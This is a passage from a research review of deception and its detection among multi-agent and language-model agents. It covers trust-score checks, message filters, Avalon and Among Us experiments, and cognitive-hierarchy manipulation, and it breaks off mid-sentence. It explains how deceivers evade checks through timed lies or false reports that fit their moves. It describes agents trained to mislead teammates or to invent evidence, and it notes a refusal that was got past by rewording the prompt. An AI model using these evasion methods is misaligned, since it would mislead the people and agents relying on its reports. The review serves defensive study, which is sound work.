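With such a large multiplier, trust recovers as fast as it falls. If the sender behaves as expected at step 12, its ten consistent actions raise trust by 3.08, more than enough to restore it completely. Since 3.7 × 0.27 is about 1, any sender can go from no trust to full trust in one step if at least 27% of its actions are consistent, and can lose all trust in one step if at least 27% are inconsistent. The receiver is therefore in effect judging a sender with a mixed record only by its latest move. A smaller multiplier would give the record more weight, but would also leave a newly exposed deceiver with influence for longer.

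The algorithm also applies a stricter test than the threshold. The threshold determines whether an action counts as consistent or inconsistent, but trust rises only if the sender takes exactly the action the receiver would have taken. A sender that picks an equally good route can therefore lose trust if it has acted inconsistently before, even though the new action counts as consistent.

### The coverage experiment

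Piazza and Behzadan tested the defence on Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task. In three phases of 6 million steps each, they trained a team of five agents, then a self-interested agent against the fixed team, then the team again against the fixed self-interested agent. The tests used one self-interested and three cooperative agents. Every agent always took the most probable action under its policy, which makes honest behaviour easier to predict.

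They compared the check with a learned message filter, a simpler version of one proposed by Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok. The filter uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress typical examples and reproduce them. After training on messages from cooperative agents, it rejects any message that differs too much from those messages. It does not take the sender's behaviour into account.

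Before the team retrained, the two defences gave similar coverage. Retraining changed the team's messages, and the filter stopped working well because it rejected honest messages written in the new code. The behaviour check performed as well as before because it compares actions with readable observations and doesn't depend on how the team encodes the rest of its communication. Its F1 score, which combines how many deceivers a detector finds with how often its accusations are correct, rose during an episode, while the filter's levelled off.

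The comparison would have been fairer if Piazza and Behzadan had retrained the filter too. Their result shows that the filter needs retraining every time the team's code changes, not that filtering fails in general.

False alarms outnumbered missed deceivers, and Piazza and Behzadan describe the defence as prone to distrust by design. Part of the imbalance could arise because each cooperative agent judges two honest teammates and one deceiver, so equal error rates would produce twice as many false alarms as misses. Another likely cause is that an agent's move depends on the messages it has received as well as on what it sees. An honest sender may have learned something from a third agent that the receiver doesn't know, and so make a sensible move that looks wrong to the receiver.

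Piazza and Behzadan also checked that the self-interested agent harmed the team through its messages and not merely by taking cells. When they made it send correct messages, the team did about as well as when it sent none. So the team loses little by ignoring this agent. Wrongly ignoring an honest teammate hurts the team more, because the team learned to communicate to divide up the map.

The self-interested agent learned to mislead a team that believed every message, and the team gained the check only afterwards. Because the agent never trained against it, the experiment measures how well the check catches deceivers that have not learned to evade it.

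### What the receiver has to know and see

The receiver can check a message against what it would have done in the sender's place, but only if both agents follow the same policy. If their policies differ, each agent has to publish a way of evaluating its actions, which Piazza and Behzadan compare to publishing an encryption key. In a fleet of vehicles from several makers, for example, an honest vehicle with different driving habits would look inconsistent. Publishing the policies would fix that, but it would also reveal to a deceiver exactly which test it has to pass. Agents also have to keep their value functions after training, although a deployed agent normally needs only its policy.

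The sender has to transmit readable observations, not only a learned code. Piazza and Behzadan regard this as an advantage because designers can then apply ordinary checks for impossible readings. They also assume that a third party verifies each agent's location. Without that check, a sender could claim to be wherever its next move would make sense.

The receiver also has to see the sender's action. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's system, agents relay information over several hops, so a false report can come from an agent the receiver cannot see. For very large groups, Piazza and Behzadan suggest recording actions only for agents within a certain radius, but this leaves the receiver with no evidence about the others.

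### A false report that fits the sender's actions

Even if all these assumptions hold, the check tests only whether the sender's action suits its report, not whether the report is true. Suppose a building has an east wing with 20 unvisited cells and a north corridor with 12. A self-interested agent near both entrances falsely reports that a wall blocks the east wing, then walks into the corridor. An honest agent that saw such a wall would do the same. The value loss is zero, so the receiver continues to trust the sender fully, and the other agents stay away from the east wing.

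The sender reveals its lie when it eventually walks through the supposed wall. By then its teammates have spent their time elsewhere, and it has the wing to itself. Verified locations would expose a lie about where the sender had been, but not one about what it saw.

A deceiver usually has many such lies to choose from, because it has only a handful of possible moves at each step but could report a vast number of maps. Many false maps would justify the move the deceiver wants to make anyway, and it needs only one that also misleads its teammates. Training could find these lies with the method Blumenkamp and Prorok used, with an added penalty for losing trust.

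The check still rules out lies that conflict with the deceiver's next move. A deceiver that has to take worse actions to maintain its story gives up reward, much as the buyer in the shop had to walk further to make a feint. The protection is strongest when the deceiver urgently wants to do what it claims is pointless, and weakest when it can wait.

Recent work describes the same difficulty in other settings. *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Piazza, 2026) notes that agents competing for resources may develop strategies that appear cooperative but serve other goals. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example from the hidden-role game Werewolf, in which one wolf truthfully accuses another to win the villagers' trust, so the message and the action are both honest and only the purpose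 is deceptive.

In another 2023 paper, Piazza and co-authors examined the limits of theory-of-mind defences more generally. According to *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), they argue that these limits depend on the setting in which the agents communicate, and show that deceivers thrive when they can exploit static play, learning biases and irrationality.

The coverage team had the first two weaknesses. Its policy was static while the self-interested agent trained, so that agent could learn exactly how the team would respond to each message. This agent's advantage disappeared once the team began to learn again. The team also had a learning bias, because its members had trained only with honest partners and had never had a reason to doubt a message. Irrationality matters because the defence infers intentions from actions, so a deceiver's poor moves no longer stand out if honest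 agents often make poor moves too.

The 2023 paper also assumes that the victim can reason about the deceiver's intentions. Alon and colleagues drop this assumption and propose a statistical detector of unusual behaviour for victims that cannot represent the deceiver's plan. They acknowledge that a deceiver could escape this detector too by imitating normal behaviour closely enough.

A deceiver can also save its lies for the moments when they matter most. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, simulated an attacker that alters messages on their way to one victim and has full access to the victim's network. The attacker chooses the victim, the messages and the moment by calculating how strongly a small change to each message would affect the victim's decision. This was the most damaging attack in half of the 30 scenarios tested, where it improved on other attacks by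 an average of 42%. In the rest, other attacks did at least as well.

A trust score that recovers quickly is especially vulnerable to carefully timed attacks. In the earlier example, a sender could mislead the receiver at step 10 after nine consistent actions, lose 0.37 of its trust and regain it at the next step. If that single lie decides who reaches a goal or avoids a collision, the later fall in trust does not reverse the outcome.

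### Predicting the message itself

A receiver that can't see a sender's actions might still be able to predict the sender's message. In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Networks*, Parada and Angeloudis use this approach in TrustCommNet, a defence for self-driving vehicles that share information by radio. A neural network uses each nearby vehicle's position and past behaviour to predict its next message. A second network compares the prediction with the actual message and produces a trust score. If the score is too low, the system blocks the message and builds a replacement from the prediction and the receiver's own observation.

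Parada and Angeloudis call the predictor a form of theory of mind, but it works more like a message filter that takes the sender's position into account, since it doesn't infer what the other vehicle wants. It can reject a message that would be normal elsewhere but makes no sense from that position. However, it learns to predict messages in one particular code, so it would probably need retraining if the vehicles changed how they communicate.

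The defence was tested against small changes to messages, chosen to make the receiving vehicles take their worst available actions. The attacker altered messages only when a vehicle strongly preferred one action over the others. Before the attacks, all the systems completed more than 99% of test episodes. The table shows how often each system succeeded when it first faced the attacker. IC3Net and MAGIC are learned communication systems without a trust check.

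| Scenario | IC3Net | MAGIC | TrustCommNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 75.5% | 90.8% | 99.3% |
| Intersection | 34.0% | 52.0% | 99.0% |
| Lane merging | 32.5% | 84.0% | 97.6% |

With further training alongside the attacker, MAGIC recovered in all three scenarios, while IC3Net failed to recover in two of them within 200,000 steps. In another test, with eight vehicles at an intersection, TrustCommNet succeeded 99.3% of the time even when five were attackers. IC3Net's success rate fell to 3.8%.

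The last result is so good that one wonders how much the vehicles needed each other's messages. With most of the senders corrupted, they must have relied largely on their own sensors and on predictions. Parada and Angeloudis do not report how the vehicles perform with communication switched off, so one can't tell how much useful information survived the check. A message is most valuable when it reports something unexpected, such as a stopped car that only the sender can see, but a prediction from position and past behaviour is also most likely to get such a message wrong. The attacker, like the self-interested agent in the coverage experiment, did not learn to fool the trust network.

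### Limiting the harm a false message can do

A receiver can also protect itself without deciding who is honest. One approach is certified robustness, a proof that a limited number of corrupted messages cannot push an agent into certain bad decisions. Standen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Sun and colleagues on training policies with such guarantees.

A voting scheme can provide this kind of guarantee. Suppose an agent receives ten messages and knows that at most two are corrupt. It could work out the best action from each of the 45 possible pairs of messages. Of these pairs, 17 contain at least one corrupt message and 28 contain none. If more than 17 pairs lead to the same action, at least one of those pairs must be free of corrupt messages, whatever the attackers send. The agent doesn't need to know the attackers' goals, see their actions or share their policy.

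But the guarantee depends on the limit of two corrupt messages. With four, only 15 of the 45 pairs would be honest. An attacker that can create extra identities can easily exceed this limit. Li and colleagues call the result manufactured consensus, and give the example of a seller who controls a group of bidders to make an item appear to be in demand. They propose that agents built on language models should record the evidence and source behind each change in their beliefs, and reject changes that rest on weak evidence. Agents would still have to establish whether two sources are independent, which is difficult.

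Voting also works poorly when information is scarce. If only one honest agent can see an obstacle, most pairs of messages won't mention it, and the vote may override that agent's report.

Another approach is to train agents to depend less on messages in the first place. Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, build on a measure of power, meaning how much one agent's expected reward depends on what another agent does. They extend it to messages. In simplified notation, the power that agent $j$ has over agent $i$ through its message is

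$$\rho_{i:j}=Q_i(h_i,m_j,a_i)-\min_{m}Q_i(h_i,m,a_i)$$

where $Q_i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward, $h_i$ is what it knows without the message, $m_j$ is the message it receives and $a_i$ is its action. The second term gives the expected reward if agent $j$ had sent the most harmful message instead. If the two terms are equal, a lie can't hurt agent $i$.

To reduce this power, Piazza and colleagues change the reward during training. The agent receives its usual reward plus a fraction, $\lambda$, of what it would have earned if the other agent had sent a harmful message and taken a harmful action for one step. A larger $\lambda$ produces a more cautious agent.

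Their first test has a red agent and a blue agent, each with a door to open. The blue agent also receives a message predicting whether the red agent will cooperate. The reward is $1/(t-1)$ if both doors are open by step $t$. A trusting blue agent opens its door at once, so the pair finishes in two steps and earns 1. With $\lambda=0.75$, the blue agent learned to take three steps, which halves the reward when its partner is honest. When the messages were adversarial, which it had not seen in training, it earned 0.497 on average, compared with 0.368 for an agent trained without the change. An agent trained directly against adversarial messages earned only slightly more, 0.499.

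In the second test, three predators search for prey on a 5 × 5 grid. Predators trained in the ordinary way, with communication always on, succeeded every time. Their success rate fell to 84% when Piazza and colleagues switched off communication, and to zero when the predators communicated in a competitive setting. Predators trained with $\lambda=0.25$ succeeded every time in all three conditions.

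The predators did no visibly worse by acting independently, because the task is easy to do alone. Each one sees 9 of the 25 cells at a time, so it can find the prey by walking around. Piazza and colleagues chose both tasks because each has more than one acceptable solution, and they note that designers must find a suitable $\lambda$ for each environment. If an agent can't do its task without information that only another agent has, no choice of $\lambda$ will make it both independent and successful. Piazza and colleagues also measure power one sender at a time, which may underestimate what several deceivers could achieve together.

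## Finding hidden opponents from what they do and say

The message check works because a receiver can see what the sender does next, but in a hidden-role game the important moves are secret. Each player knows how many opponents are among its apparent teammates, but has to work out who they are from results, votes and conversation. These games suit research on deception because the experimenter knows every player's true role and can measure how wrong the other players' beliefs about it are.

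### A probability for every assignment of roles

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepRole, an agent that learned the board game *The Resistance: Avalon* by playing against itself. Three of the five players belong to the Resistance, and the other two are spies who know each other's identity. One Resistance member, Merlin, knows everyone's role, and one spy is the Assassin. A game has up to five rounds.

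1. A player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and all five players vote openly on the proposal. If most of them reject it, another player proposes a team.
2. Each member of the team secretly chooses whether the mission should succeed or fail. Resistance members must choose success, while spies can choose either.
3. A single choice of failure sinks the mission. Everyone learns how many members chose failure, but not which ones.

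The Resistance wins after three successful missions, unless the Assassin then guesses who Merlin is. The spies win after three failures.

There are ten possible pairs of spies, two ways to pick the Assassin from a pair and three ways to pick Merlin from the rest, which makes 60 possible assignments of roles. DeepRole keeps a probability for each one and updates all of them as the game goes on:

$$b(\theta\mid h)\propto b(\theta)\,C(h,\theta)\prod_i \pi_i(h\mid\theta)$$

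Here $\theta$ is an assignment, $h$ is the public history of the game and $b(\theta)$ is the starting probability of 1/60. The term $\pi_i(h\mid\theta)$ is the probability that player $i$ would have acted as it did under that assignment. $C$ is 0 if the history rules the assignment out and 1 otherwise.

### Updating after a failed mission

Suppose player A is an ordinary Resistance member. Two of the other players, B, C, D and E, must be spies, so A starts with a probability of 1/6 for each of the six possible pairs. B and C go on the first mission, which fails because exactly one of them chose failure. Assume that a spy on a mission chooses failure 80% of the time. A lone spy produces this result with probability 0.8, while two spies produce it with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. D and E can't both be spies, because then neither B nor C could have chosen failure.

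These weights add up to 3.52, and dividing each by that total gives the second column below. A's suspicion of B rises only from 0.50 to 0.55, because the failure doesn't show which of the two was responsible. If A had gone on the mission with B, A would have known that B was a spy.

A, B and D then go on a second mission, which succeeds. The last two columns show A's new beliefs under two assumptions about the spies. Eager spies still choose failure 80% of the time, while patient spies let this mission succeed 80% of the time to look loyal.

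| Possible spies | After the failed mission | After the success, if spies are eager | After the success, if spies are patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| B and D | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| B and E | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| C and D | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| C and E | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| D and E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A wrongly assumes that the spies are eager, it becomes fairly confident that C and E are the spies, although the evidence barely supports this. A patient spy pretends to be a Resistance member, and A can allow for that only if the policy it assumes for spies includes such pretence.

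DeepRole computes a strategy for every role instead of using a fixed percentage. It does this with counterfactual regret minimisation, which simulates play against itself and shifts towards actions that would have earned more. The spies' strategy can therefore include letting a mission succeed for cover, and DeepRole uses this strategy when it updates its beliefs. Avalon has at least $10^{56}$ situations that a player could distinguish, far too many to search, so DeepRole looks only a little way ahead and uses 45 neural networks to estimate each side's chances from there.

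The factor $C$ corrects an error caused by considering each player separately. If D and E were the spies, B and C would certainly have chosen success, so multiplying their individual probabilities would give the impossible pair of D and E a weight of 1. Without the correction, A would assign that pair a probability of 0.22 after the first mission.

### How well DeepRole identified spies

Serrino and colleagues tested DeepRole with people on a website for Avalon players. In groups with four humans, DeepRole won 60% of its 80 games as the fifth player, while a human fifth player won 48%. As a Resistance member, it won 51% of games, compared with 40% for humans, but it played only 37 such games, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer for groups with four copies of DeepRole, where a fifth copy won 34% of its Resistance games and a human won 26%. DeepRole had never trained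 on human games and ignored the chat, so it found spies entirely from their actions.

With human teammates, DeepRole's beliefs quickly approached the truth in games where three missions succeeded. When three missions failed, it was often because DeepRole had not identified the spies correctly.

Removing the step that rules out impossible role assignments made DeepRole weaker, so more accurate beliefs about roles do improve play. But that step uses only logic, without reasoning about what anyone wants. DeepRole also beat LogicBot, a hand-written agent that relies on this kind of logic alone. LogicBot doesn't plan ahead as DeepRole does, however, so the comparison can't show how much DeepRole gained from interpreting other players' choices. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) has since reported exact solutions for several versions of Avalon with up to six players.

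### Rewarding agents for predicting beliefs

DeepRole's designers wrote the formula for its beliefs by hand. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) instead gave agents an extra reward for predicting what other agents believed.

The task has two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two hiders get more reward when they are close to the target and when a seeker is far from it. The hiders can sense a weighted sum of their distances from the target, while the seeker must infer the target from their movements. The hiders are the deceivers, because they do best by staying near the target without revealing which landmark it is.

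Each agent's neural network contains a layer that represents its beliefs about which landmark is the target and how much each agent's distance counts. Training compares this layer with the truth. The rest of the network can carry other information, but a penalty discourages it from duplicating the beliefs, so that the agent has to use the belief layer when it acts. In some versions, the agent also predicts the contents of the other agents' belief layers, and its reward becomes

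$$r=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,e$$

where $e$ is its average error in predicting the others' beliefs and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. Agents need access to one another's beliefs for this during training, but not afterwards.

| Training | Hiders' average reward | Seeker's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No belief layer | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| Both sides have beliefs about the task | 2.21 | −15.17 |
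| Hiders also earn a reward for predicting beliefs | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Seeker also earns a reward for predicting beliefs | 1.64 | −14.01 |

The extra reward for learning to predict beliefs helped whichever side received it, the deceiving hiders or the seeker they targeted, and hurt the other side. Hiders with the reward sometimes swapped landmarks, which could confuse an observer, while a seeker with the reward moved to a landmark more decisively. Oguntola and colleagues did not test giving it to both sides at once.

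This is fairly direct evidence that modelling beliefs helps, because the last two rows differ from the second only in the added prediction task and its reward. The evidence would be stronger with a control group rewarded for predicting something else, such as the other agents' next positions. An agent can also earn the reward by reaching situations where others' beliefs are easy to predict, which isn't quite the same as understanding them. A hider might do this by keeping the seeker permanently undecided. The scores need some caution because they come from the best training settings over five runs, and because the printed formula for the seeker's reward gives the bonus for reaching the wrong landmark, contrary to the text.

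### Rewarding agents for changing beliefs

A deceiver can also receive a reward for making others' beliefs less accurate. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, call their version Bayesian belief manipulation. They tested it in *Rescue the General*, a game with four blue soldiers, one red and one green. At least two blue soldiers have to drag a general to the edge of the map before the red soldier finds and shoots him. The green soldier cuts down trees and has no stake in the fight. The red soldier can see which team everyone is on, but the blue soldiers know only their own.

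The method assumes that observers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and know the policy of each role, though not which role a particular soldier has. For each action, the red soldier estimates how much an observer's belief that it is red would grow:

$$F=\frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a\mid\hat h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a\mid\hat h)\,\hat P(z)}$$

Here $\pi_z$ is the policy of role $z$, and $\hat P(z)$ is the red soldier's estimate of how likely the observer thinks that role is. The history $\hat h$ is what the red soldier thinks the observer thinks it has seen. Its reward at each step is then

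$$r=r_{\text{game}}-\alpha\log F$$

with the second term added up over the observers. The red soldier gains when $F$ is below 1, meaning that its action makes it look less red.

Suppose a blue observer assigns a red soldier a probability of 0.2 of being red, 0.2 of being green and 0.6 of being blue. The soldier walks towards the trees, which green soldiers do 60% of the time and the others 10% of the time. The denominator is 0.2, so $F$ is 0.5. The observer's suspicion that the soldier is red halves to 0.1, and the soldier earns a bonus of 0.69 before scaling. If the soldier instead shot at the general, which red soldiers might do 50% of the time and the others 5%, $F$ would be 3.57. The observer's suspicion would rise to 0.71, and the soldier would lose 1.27.

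If an observer satisfied these assumptions and also knew what the red soldier had seen, the soldier's average bonus over many actions would be zero or less, because the observer would expect whatever red soldiers often do. A red soldier can earn a positive average bonus only when the observer is wrong about the soldier's policy or about what the soldier has seen. In one of Aitchison and colleagues' examples, a red soldier shoots at a general that a nearby blue soldier doesn't know is there. The shot reveals nothing to the blue soldier, who doesn't know what it was aimed at.

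The blue soldiers were neural networks that learned to predict roles without explicitly applying Bayes' rule. By the end of training, they gave the true roles an average probability of 0.62 when the red soldier earned the bonus and 0.71 when it didn't. Predictions based only on the number of soldiers on each team would score 0.66. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceptive red soldier left its opponents worse informed than if they had seen nothing. That conclusion is not secure, because with only four training runs per group the margin of error is about 0.08.

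The red soldier gained much less in the game itself. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where −10 means that blue always rescues the general. The blue team took longer to learn a winning strategy but eventually did just as well. Without the bonus, the red soldier did not learn to deceive. The green soldier learned to deceive even though it earned no bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that it was trying not to look green because red soldiers had begun to pose as green and blue soldiers had turned hostile.

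### Learning to listen and to speak

Conversation gives players more evidence about hidden roles, but also more ways to mislead. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to play a simplified version of *Among Us*. Four crewmates try to complete tasks while one impostor tries to kill them. When a crewmate finds a body, the survivors each speak twice and then vote on whom to eject.

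Sarkar and colleagues divided the crewmates' training into separate parts to test the effect of each. Reinforcement learning rewarded the crewmates for completing tasks and winning. In listening training, the researchers asked each crewmate after every message whom it would vote for, and trained it to give the true impostor a higher probability. Speaking training rewarded a crewmate when its message made the others more likely to identify the impostor. If a message raised the sum of the crewmates' probabilities for the true impostor from 1.2 to 1.9, the speaker received a reward of 0.7.

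The untrained model and a version with 7 billion parameters each won less than 20% of games. Reinforcement learning alone beat both, but the crewmates remained poor at finding the impostor. Even when a model started with listening training, reinforcement learning alone soon made it vote for everyone with equal probability. Adding the listening task during reinforcement learning greatly raised the win rate, and speaking training raised it a little more. The complete method won twice as often as reinforcement learning alone.

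These comparisons separate the effect of learning to infer roles from the effects of longer training or a larger model. However, the agents benefited mainly from learning who the impostor was, not what other players believed. Only the speaking reward used other players' beliefs, and it added relatively little because, Sarkar and colleagues explain, crewmates who had learned only to listen already shared their suspicions in coherent sentences.

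The researchers next trained impostors with the speaking reward reversed, so that an impostor was rewarded for moving crewmates' beliefs away from the truth. The two sides took turns training against each other, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. The impostors learned to copy the crewmates' way of speaking and to accuse players who accused them. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the impostor.

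The crewmates also learned to invent evidence, because they were rewarded for messages that shifted the others' suspicion towards the true impostor, whether or not those messages were accurate. A player that trusted only those who told the truth would therefore distrust some of its own teammates.

In early experiments, the crewmates sometimes all learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke. This worked almost perfectly until the impostor learned the convention. Sarkar and colleagues prevented such conventions by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so the others could not rely on a private rule.

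### Writing out what others believe

A language model can also write down its beliefs about the other players before it decides whom to accuse. Wang and co-authors introduced one such method, recursive contemplation, in 2024. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *AVCORP* that it raised win rates in Avalon. In their version, the model first works out which side each player is probably on. It then considers what the suspects want it to believe, and checks whether it has enough evidence and whether its conclusion fits earlier rounds.

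Saad and colleagues used this method to help build AVCORP, a collection of 250 Avalon games written by language models. They simplified the game by removing Merlin and the Assassin, and made one Good player the Investigator. After each round, the Investigator records a case for and against each of the other four players, a level of suspicion, and a first-order belief (what that player believes). For strong suspects, it adds a second-order belief about how they want to influence others. It then writes a statement to make and names the players it suspects.

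For each record, GPT-5.4 wrote one version with recursive contemplation and another with ReAct, a method that alternates between reasoning and checking evidence. A second model judged the recursive contemplation version better 64% of the time. This result reflects the judge's preference for one kind of reasoning and doesn't show which method finds more deceivers.

The chosen records correctly named both Evil players at the end of 93% of games. Mission results alone were enough to identify the pair in only 12 of the 250 games, so most of the useful evidence came from the conversation. The 93% probably overstates what a single attempt would achieve, because the judge saw the true roles and used them to break ties. The dialogue may also be easier to interpret than human conversation, since the models that wrote it knew who was Evil and were told to use particular deceptive tactics.

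Saad and colleagues used 225 of the games to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate the records, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. They also trained some versions to label each player's tactic, such as cherry-picking or deflection.

The table shows how often each version named exactly the two Evil players at the end of a game, and its F1 score over all rounds of the human games. It includes only versions trained with an improved set of rewards. The results without tactic labels are averages of three training runs, while those with labels come from a single run.

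| Version | 25 generated games: both named | 20 human games: both named | Human games: F1 over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Imitation | 39% | 40% | 0.56 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 64% | 40% | 0.60 |
| No training, with tactic labels | 48% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Imitation, with tactic labels | 48% | 45% | 0.54 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, with tactic labels | 72% | 35% | 0.58 |

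The best version solved 18 of the 25 generated games, as many as Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12. This is impressive for such a small model, but it had trained on games of exactly this kind. (Claude Opus 5.5 at first refused to continue in 16 games because its provider's system took the request for a reasoning record as an attempt to extract its reasoning. It answered once Saad and colleagues had reworded the instructions.)

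The human games had six players and included Merlin and other special roles. Every trained version scored higher over all rounds than the untrained model, but the final verdicts did not reliably improve. Part of the gain came from accusing more players. There were always two hidden opponents to find, but the untrained model named between 1.2 and 1.6 players per round on average, while the trained versions named between 2.1 and 3.1.

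The prompt mattered more for final verdicts than reinforcement learning did. A fuller prompt, with more of the game's history, the number of players to name and advice on how to weigh the evidence, raised the untrained model's average from 3 to 6 correct verdicts out of 20. With that prompt, the versions trained by imitation averaged 8.5, and those then trained further with reinforcement learning averaged 6.6.

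These results don't show that writing out other players' beliefs helped, because all the trained versions did so and Saad and colleagues did not train one without those fields. The rewards checked that the model stated a first-order belief for every player and reserved second-order beliefs for strong suspects, but not whether those beliefs were right. Reinforcement learning helped most in the generated games when the improved rewards scored the model on judging each player's side correctly and suspecting Evil players more than Good ones. As with Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates, the benefit came from training on the correct roles.

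### Winning without deceiving

Who wins a game can be a misleading measure of deception and detection, though researchers often use it. Mirakhor (2026) shows why in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Among Us*, an impostor can win without changing anyone's mind, by killing efficiently or surviving until time runs out, and crewmates can eject the impostor through a lucky vote.

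Mirakhor ran more than 8,700 games of *Among Us* with 21 language models and asked the players how strongly they suspected one another before and after each discussion. An impostor's deceptive efficacy is how much the crewmates' average suspicion of it falls during a discussion. If suspicion rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the impostor scores −0.10.

When each model played against copies of itself, all 21 had negative average scores, from −0.005 to −0.167. Discussion made the crewmates more suspicious of the impostor, but impostors still won about a quarter of the games. Their win rate depended heavily on the rules, rising from about 7% for a lone impostor to 54% for two impostors facing four crewmates. The crewmates' accuracy changed much less, falling from roughly 0.88 to 0.75.

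In games between different models, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated at 0.81 with how accurately it identified impostors. Its rating as an impostor correlated at only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy and 0.47 with a measure combining kills and survival. More sophisticated rating systems did no better, because they also used only wins and losses. Crewmates' ratings also correlated at 0.83 with how far they agreed on whom to vote for, since finding the impostor helps little if the others vote for someone else.

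These results cast doubt on the common finding that reasoning models are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* cites earlier work that reports this finding based on Elo ratings, but a high Elo rating as an impostor could partly reflect skill at killing and staying alive.

But negative scores don't prove that the impostors were bad liars. Mirakhor's simulator compared players' claims with their actual movements and alerted listeners when it detected a lie, an advantage that ordinary players lack. It also gave impostors an alibi and a choice of three lies, so the experiment didn't test whether models could devise a cover story. And the score reflects everything said in the meeting, not just the impostor's lie. If a witness's evidence would have raised suspicion by 0.30 and the impostor's defence limited the rise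 to 0.10, the impostor would still score −0.10, even though its lie had worked. Measuring the lie's effect would require replaying the same meeting with the impostor silent.

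## How an agent that reasons more deeply can deceive one that reasons less

Players of a hidden-role game know that some of the others are lying. An agent that cannot imagine an opponent trying to mislead it is worse off, because it will find an innocent explanation for whatever a deceiver does. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) study such agents in *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy*.

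### Why the deeper agent is missing from the list

In a strict hierarchy, a level $k$ agent models others only as level $k-1$. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz build this limit into their definition of the interactive POMDP. With levels numbered from −1, the set of situations that agent $i$ considers possible is

$$IS_{i,k}=S\times M_{j,k-1}$$

where $S$ is the set of physical states and $M_{j,k-1}$ is the set of models of the other agent, $j$. When a level 0 agent meets a level 1 agent, every hypothesis on its list is therefore wrong, and Bayes' rule can only share out the probability among them.

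An opponent that reasons more deeply can still deceive an agent that models many shallower opponents. The agents in *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), for example, consider every level below their own but have no model of an opponent at their own level or above.

Adding the deeper agent to the receiver's list of possible senders makes the list circular. A complete model of a level 1 sender includes the level 0 receiver that the sender has in mind, along with that receiver's list. If the list now includes the level 1 sender, the model contains itself and never ends. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow for endlessly nested beliefs in principle but approximate them with finite nesting, because exact solutions cannot be computed in general.

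Self-reference can also produce contradictions. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, Bob has described her correctly, so his assumption is right. If she doesn't, his assumption is wrong. *A Yabloesque paradox* (Başkent, 2018) describes this puzzle, the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox, as a two-person version of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Alon and colleagues appeal to this kind of difficulty when they argue that an agent cannot correctly infer the intentions of one that reasons more deeply.

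Their argument applies to agents whose models form a strict hierarchy, but not to every agent with limited computing power. In the earlier signalling game, the target knew exactly how often weak signallers bluffed, because an equilibrium assumes that players know each other's strategies. A level 0 receiver could also learn from experience that some senders start out generous and later turn stingy, and add that pattern to its models of senders without attributing beliefs to them. The interactive POMDP allows such crude models, which would let the receiver predict the deceiver's behaviour without understanding the reason for it. Even a receiver with no suitable model can notice that its predictions keep failing.

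### The repeated ultimatum game

Alon and colleagues show how the missing hypothesis puts an agent at a disadvantage in a bargaining game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, it gets the offer and the sender keeps the rest. If it refuses, both get nothing.

The level 0 receiver thinks it faces one of three level −1 senders. The random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability and ignores the receiver's replies. The other two have a threshold, $\eta$, of 0.1 or 0.5. If the receiver accepts an offer of $a$, the sender gains $1-a-\eta$, so a sender with a threshold of 0.5 profits only by offering less than half. Threshold senders consider only the current round. They offer more after a refusal, up to their limit, and less after an acceptance.

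The receiver's best response depends on which sender it faces. It can raise a threshold sender's offers by refusing them, so it refuses until the sender won't go higher or too few rounds remain to justify waiting. Alon and colleagues count this as deception too, although a level −1 sender has no beliefs to falsify. Refusing a random sender's offer only loses the money, so a receiver that believes its partner is random accepts everything.

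A level 1 sender would therefore like the receiver to think it is random. Both sides know the starting probabilities and how erratic the agents are, and both see every offer and reply, so the sender can plan the deception precisely by calculating what the receiver would believe after any offer. Alon and colleagues compare this to a "white-box" attack on a machine-learning system, in which the attacker has the system's full design, though a real deceiver would rarely know its victim so well.

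### Posing as a random sender

The level 1 sender opens with a fairly high offer. Threshold senders choose between offers with the exponential rule from the earlier sharing example, known as softmax, at a temperature of 0.1, so the probability that one of them opens with an offer of $a$ is

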